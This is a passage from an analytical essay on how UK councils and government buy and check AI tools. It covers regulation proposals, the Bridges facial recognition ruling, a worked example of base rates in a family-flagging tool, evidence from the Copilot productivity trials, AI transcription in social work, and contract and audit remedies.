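A new regulator would take time and money. Parliament would probably have to pass a law, and the regulator would then compete with the public bodies it oversaw for scarce specialists. Sanchez-Graells and Mackenzie-Gray Scott both want it well funded, but neither the 2023 briefing nor the 2026 paper gives a cost. Public bodies awarded more than 13 AI contracts a week in 2026, by Piggott's count, and a licensing body would also have to deal with tools built in-house. Sanchez-Graells would accept some delay because he wants to slow adoption. But a delay would also harm any family that the tool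 would have helped sooner. Licensing only the uses where an error could seriously harm someone would shorten the queue for licences.

Existing regulators already have considerable powers. The Information Commissioner's Office can fine a public body or order it to stop using personal data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate breaches of equality law. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that the UK relies on existing regulators because it judges them best placed to understand the context. Sanchez-Graells replies that each covers only part of the field, and that public bodies are so secretive about AI that regulators struggle to know where to look. Secrecy is perhaps the more serious problem, but requiring councils to publish transparency records would address it at much lower cost than creating a new authority.

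By contrast, *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association techUK, calls procurement "one of the most consequential control points in AI adoption". A regulator could not negotiate every contract, so public bodies would need to buy well even if they also needed a licence.

Direct awards often have lawful explanations. There may be only one supplier, or an emergency, or a public body may want a prototype that nobody else has developed. Good Law Project says the Cabinet Office failed to explain why so many AI deals were made without competition. The published totals do not show the legal ground for each award, so someone would have to check the larger ones individually to judge whether they were justified.

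Outside regulation and open competition can also work against each other. A licensing authority would ask suppliers for test results and documents, which Microsoft could produce more easily than a start-up could. The authority could limit this advantage by testing a product once and letting other public bodies reuse the results.

### Where the critics and the institute part

The institute and these critics agree on much of what is wrong. Sanchez-Graells cites the institute's work on weak guidance, and both think suppliers know far more than buyers. The institute also does not oppose regulation. Mackenzie-Gray Scott draws on a survey by the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which 72% of the public said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

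The critics differ over who should have the power to refuse a system. The institute's taskforce would advise councils and strengthen their bargaining position, but a council could still buy a tool that the taskforce thought harmful. Sanchez-Graells and Mackenzie-Gray Scott would let an outside body stop the purchase. Good Law Project wants more competition, which would help with price and choice but would not protect the public if no bidder had a tool that worked.

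If councils can learn to test suppliers' claims, the institute's cheaper reforms may be enough for everyday office tools. But even a council that tests well has a budget to meet and a backlog to clear, so the case for an outside check remains strong for tools that flag families or delay benefit payments.

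## Whether a public buyer can check what a supplier claims

The Ada Lovelace Institute's reforms and Good Law Project's call for more competition both depend on a buyer being able to tell whether a tool works. If a council can't do that, clearer guidance will do little good, and more bidders will only give it more claims it can't test. A regulator would face the same technical problem, but it could have one team of specialists examine a product that each council now has to examine separately.

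The courts have already considered whether a public body may skip the checking and rely on the supplier.

### Taking the manufacturer's word

South Wales Police began trialling live facial recognition in April 2017. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software from NEC compared their faces with a watchlist. Edward Bridges challenged the scheme in court. He argued, among other things, that the force had breached the Public Sector Equality Duty because it had never found out whether the software made more mistakes about women or people from ethnic minorities. He lost at first, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020).

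One of the force's officers had reviewed 290 alerts from about a year of use, of which 82 were correct and 208 were false. White north Europeans made up 98% of the people in the correct alerts and 98.5% of those in the false ones, so he concluded that he had seen no bias. Alerts about women were false more often than alerts about men (82% compared with 66%), but many of the false alerts about women came from two faces on the watchlist that were so generic that they matched a lot of people.

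The judges objected that he had counted only people who triggered an alert. On his figures, about three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white north Europeans. That would be a terrible record if the cameras had scanned 300 such people and a very good one if they had scanned 30,000. Testing for bias required that total, but nobody knew it. The force had almost immediately deleted the data of people who did not match, which was a sensible way to protect their privacy.

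NEC would not disclose the exact make-up of its training data, which a manager at one of its subsidiaries said was commercially sensitive. The manager stated that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that without the exact details neither he nor the police could tell whether the software was biased.

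The Court of Appeal did not decide which of them was right. It held that the police had never tried to find out, either themselves or through someone independent, whether the software had an unacceptable bias. NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the force could not delegate its equality duty. Having an officer review every match was not enough, because people also misidentify faces. The judges added that the duty applies in full during a trial of the technology, when gathering this information is perhaps even more important.

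Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, describe the dilemma as whether the government or the person affected should bear the burden of testing a government algorithm. Bridges could hardly have done the testing himself, because he had no access to the software or the deleted data. But the ruling requires only reasonable steps, and the judges did not say which test would have been enough. The duty also binds the police, not NEC. A council can cite the case as a reason to reject a secretive supplier, but can't use it to make the supplier disclose its files.

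### A tool that is right 90% of the time

An invented example can help show how hard the testing would be. A supplier says that its tool for finding children at risk gives the right answer for 90% of families who are at risk and 90% of those who are not. A council runs it on 1,000 families, 50 of whom are actually at risk.

The tool flags 45 of the 50 families at risk and misses five. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, or 10%. Social workers receive 140 flags, and just under a third are right. The supplier's claim is true even though most of the flagged families are not at risk. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about 950 of the 1,000 families, so its supplier could advertise 95% accuracy.

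The result also depends on how many families in the area are at risk. If only ten in 1,000 were, the same tool would flag 108 families, of whom nine, or one in twelve, would be at risk. Accurate results from one council can therefore be misleading for another.

To discover all this, the council needs a definition of "at risk" that someone can check later, a set of past cases that the supplier did not use to build the tool, and information about what happened to the families the tool did not flag. That information is the hardest to get, because the five missed families are scattered among 860. If social workers looked closely at 100 of the 860, chosen at random, they would more likely than not find none of the five, and they would intrude on 100 families nobody had reason to suspect.

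Testing for bias is harder still. Suppose ten of the 50 at-risk families are Black. The tool should find nine of them. If it finds seven, that could be bias or bad luck, since an unbiased tool would find seven or fewer about one time in fourteen. A single council may not have enough cases to tell which. Its records may also mislead it, because they show which families social workers investigated, so children whom nobody noticed will appear safe.

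None of these checks requires the supplier's code or training data. The council has to be able to run the tool on its own cases, keep good records and employ someone who can do the calculations. So a buyer can often measure a tool's error rate without the supplier revealing anything confidential. Finding out why the tool is wrong is harder, as North Tyneside's staff discovered with their fraud scores, and requires the supplier's help.

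### What suppliers hold back

Councils often don't get the data they need to assess a product. People who spoke to Machirori and Studman said that suppliers cited intellectual property when councils asked for it. Buyers were partly at fault, because those who did not know exactly what to ask for tended to make broad requests, which suppliers refused outright. A specific request, such as one for error rates by age group, is harder to refuse.

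Most councils did not know how to monitor a tool after buying it, so they left that to suppliers, who could then "mark their own homework". Some councils had handed over their data to train a system without settling whether they would get it back. They could later have to pay for the insights drawn from that data, including evidence they needed to judge the product.

Both buyers and suppliers told Machirori and Studman that official frameworks didn't make clear whether or how anyone had vetted the suppliers or their technology. The company listed on a framework may not have built the tool, so a council may have to put its technical questions to a reseller who doesn't know the answers. Some suppliers avoided the official routes and sold directly to councils, which left even less room for scrutiny.

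These accounts come from interviews, and nobody has counted how often suppliers refuse. But the complaint also has some support in the public record, which shows that NEC refused in the Bridges case and that Xantura requested confidentiality in Hackney.

### What the Copilot trials measured

Accuracy is only one kind of claim. Suppliers and ministers also say that AI saves time, which sounds easier to check.

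The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports the government's own test of Copilot, which covered 20,000 government employees from 30 September to 31 December 2024. They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*, and 82% would not want to go back to working without Copilot. The time saved is just under 6% of a seven-and-a-half-hour working day.

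That figure is an average of what users thought they had saved. The trial also aimed to increase satisfaction at work, reduce effort, improve quality and cut time spent on routine tasks, according to the ministerial statement published by UK Parliament (2025). A survey of users is a good way to measure satisfaction but a poor way to measure time, because people are bad at estimating how long a task took, let alone how long it would have taken without the software.

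The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial, with 1,000 licences for three months, and published a separate evaluation, which Thomas and Woolgar (2025) announced in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*. Many of the department's users also reported saving time, but the evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity" (quoted by jsr6720 in *AI net zero productivity in real office settings*). Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. Neurodiverse staff were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other users, which might justify buying it for them even if it did not increase the department's output.

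The two evaluations are compatible. People can finish an email sooner without the department producing more or better work, especially if the saved minutes are scattered through the day. The department's evaluation also doesn't rule out a productivity gain, since colleagues may not notice one of 6%. Still, a minister deciding whether to pay for licences across government would get a very different impression from "26 minutes a day" than from "no evidence of improved productivity".

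In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute published a briefing by Sumedha Deshmukh and Matt Davies on claims like these. Their colleague Parker (2026), in *Measuring up*, explains that productivity is the ratio of what an organisation produces to what it spends, which is hard to apply to public services because they are often free to use. Counting knee operations, for example, leaves out whether patients can walk afterwards. Deshmukh and Davies found that studies usually measured only time or money saved, rarely included the lifetime cost of the technology, and seldom followed up a pilot. Some surveys did not let people answer that a task had taken longer.

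The Ada Lovelace Institute also criticised studies that use AI to judge which jobs AI can do. Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* describes the problem as circular. AI companies also fund or publish part of the research, which again raises the problem of suppliers assessing themselves. According to the briefing, "a single productivity estimate or methodology can contribute to decisions to spend billions" (quoted in Markson (2026), *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

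The briefing did not single out any studies for criticism, which makes it less useful to a buyer who wants to know which numbers to distrust. It has had no visible effect on the government's use of its preferred estimate, potential gains of up to £45 billion a year. A minister cited that figure again on 26 May, two weeks after the briefing came out, in answer to a question about AI and efficiency, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). Up to £36 billion of the gains would come from simplifying and automating how services are delivered.

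Better methods exist. The government's AI Security Institute designed a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to do a task with or without AI and so does not depend on their own estimates. It chose tasks that needed no specialist knowledge so that the results would apply to many occupations, but this means a council can't use them to tell how well a tool will work in child protection. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity*, the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute instead looked for frequent, repetitive work and settled on two jobs, one of which was answering staff queries about recruitment. That job is narrow, but someone can check whether each answer was right.

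### Notes that a social worker has to check

Claims about AI transcription in social work concern both time and accuracy. The tools record a conversation between a social worker and a family and draft the notes. The Ada Lovelace Institute began its *Transcribing trust* project to learn why councils were adopting them and how to evaluate them better. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for social care. The institute published the results in February 2026.

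Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that almost all the social workers said the AI transcription tools brought meaningful benefits. They wanted to spend less time on paperwork and more with the people in their care. But councils had mostly evaluated efficiency, not the effect on those people. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the institute as calling the councils' approach to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". The risks include bias and "hallucinations", or text that the tool has made up.

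An invented sentence matters more in a social care record than in meeting minutes, because it could influence whether a child stays at home. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* reports that social workers took full responsibility for the notes, but differed widely in how reliable they thought the tools were and in how long they spent checking. This makes time saved a misleading measure of success on its own, because a social worker who barely reads the draft will save the most time and let through the most errors.

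Parker writes that some managers implied they might use the saved time to raise caseloads, which could leave the council worse off if it drove social workers out of the profession. Interviews can't establish how often the tools make mistakes, because that requires comparing a sample of notes with the recordings. People who had chosen to use the tools may also have been more enthusiastic than their colleagues.

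The housing ministry plans something similar for its own tool. According to MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), it will run continuous automated checks on the accuracy of transcripts, the quality of summaries and bias. Because government is building the tool, no supplier can block these checks by claiming trade secrecy. But the ministry will be assessing its own product, so councils would have more reason to trust the results if it published them and let someone outside repeat the checks.

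### Making claims testable

Pilots are the obvious remedy, and Machirori and Studman recommend that councils build the capacity to run them. For the family-flagging tool, the council would decide beforehand how many at-risk families the tool may miss, how many others it may wrongly flag, and when to stop. It would then run the tool without acting on the flags and compare them with what social workers found. Hackney's pilot worked roughly like this. The council can't act on the flags at first, because if a flagged family got help and did well, it couldn't tell whether the help had worked or the family had been safe all along. But it can't hold back for long if the tool seems to be finding children in danger. In a second stage, it could give the flags to some teams and not others, and compare how families fared.

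In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises public spending, found that central government had no systematic way of bringing together what it learned from AI pilots and few examples of successful use at scale. Sharing results would be especially useful to councils, because a single council may have too few cases to test a supplier's claim. If a supplier promised that its tool would correctly flag 90% of Black families, a result of seven out of ten in one council would prove little, but 70 out of 100 across ten councils would be very hard to explain as bad luck. The councils would have to define risk in the same way and be willing to publish failures.

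Contracts can require a supplier to hand over error logs, give notice of updates, allow independent testing and refund the council if performance falls short. Machirori and Studman point to public bodies in the United States that have begun to use contract templates with explicit routes to redress. A clause that requires only "90% accuracy" would let the tool in the example pass while two-thirds of its flags were wrong, so the contract has to set separate limits for missed families and for false flags. The council also has to measure the tool's performance, or it won't know when the supplier has broken these terms. A large supplier may refuse to accept such terms from a small council.

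An independent auditor could inspect a product in confidence, which answers the objection about trade secrets, and the judges in the Bridges case treated independent verification as an acceptable way to check. But the report would go out of date. NEC typically released a new version of its algorithm every year, and other software changes much faster. If the supplier chooses and pays the auditor, the buyer also has to consider whether the auditor might be lenient to keep the supplier's business. An audit of the product can't establish how well it will work with one council's patchy records, so the council would still need a local pilot, though a shorter one. The institute wants frameworks to meet a common standard, which would at least let a buyer see what had been vetted.

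The government's assurance tools are much weaker than an audit. In November 2024 it consulted on AI Management Essentials, a voluntary self-assessment for companies that develop or use AI. The questions cover how a company manages AI in general, and a well-managed company can still sell a tool that doesn't work for a particular council. The government's September 2025 roadmap for third-party assurance focused on building a profession of auditors, beginning with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. That is a reasonable place to start, since compulsory audits need competent auditors. But outside regulated fields such as medical devices, a supplier can still sell most AI tools to a public body without passing any independent test.

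Suppliers have fair objections to some of this. A company that opened its training data to hundreds of councils could expect some of it to reach competitors, and the data may include material the company has no right to share. The cost of repeated audits would be hardest for small firms to bear. NEC's witness also complained that Jain had described facial recognition software in general rather than NEC's product, and evidence of bias in one system does not prove bias in another. Most of these objections apply to disclosing how a tool was made, and are much weaker against letting a buyer run it on test cases and count the mistakes.

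The hardest objection to answer is Xantura's, about Hackney, that a good model will fail if the council supplies late or incomplete data. A supplier can't reasonably guarantee results that depend on someone else's records. The contract would have to specify what data the council must provide and how often, so the council would need to examine its own records as closely as the supplier's claims.
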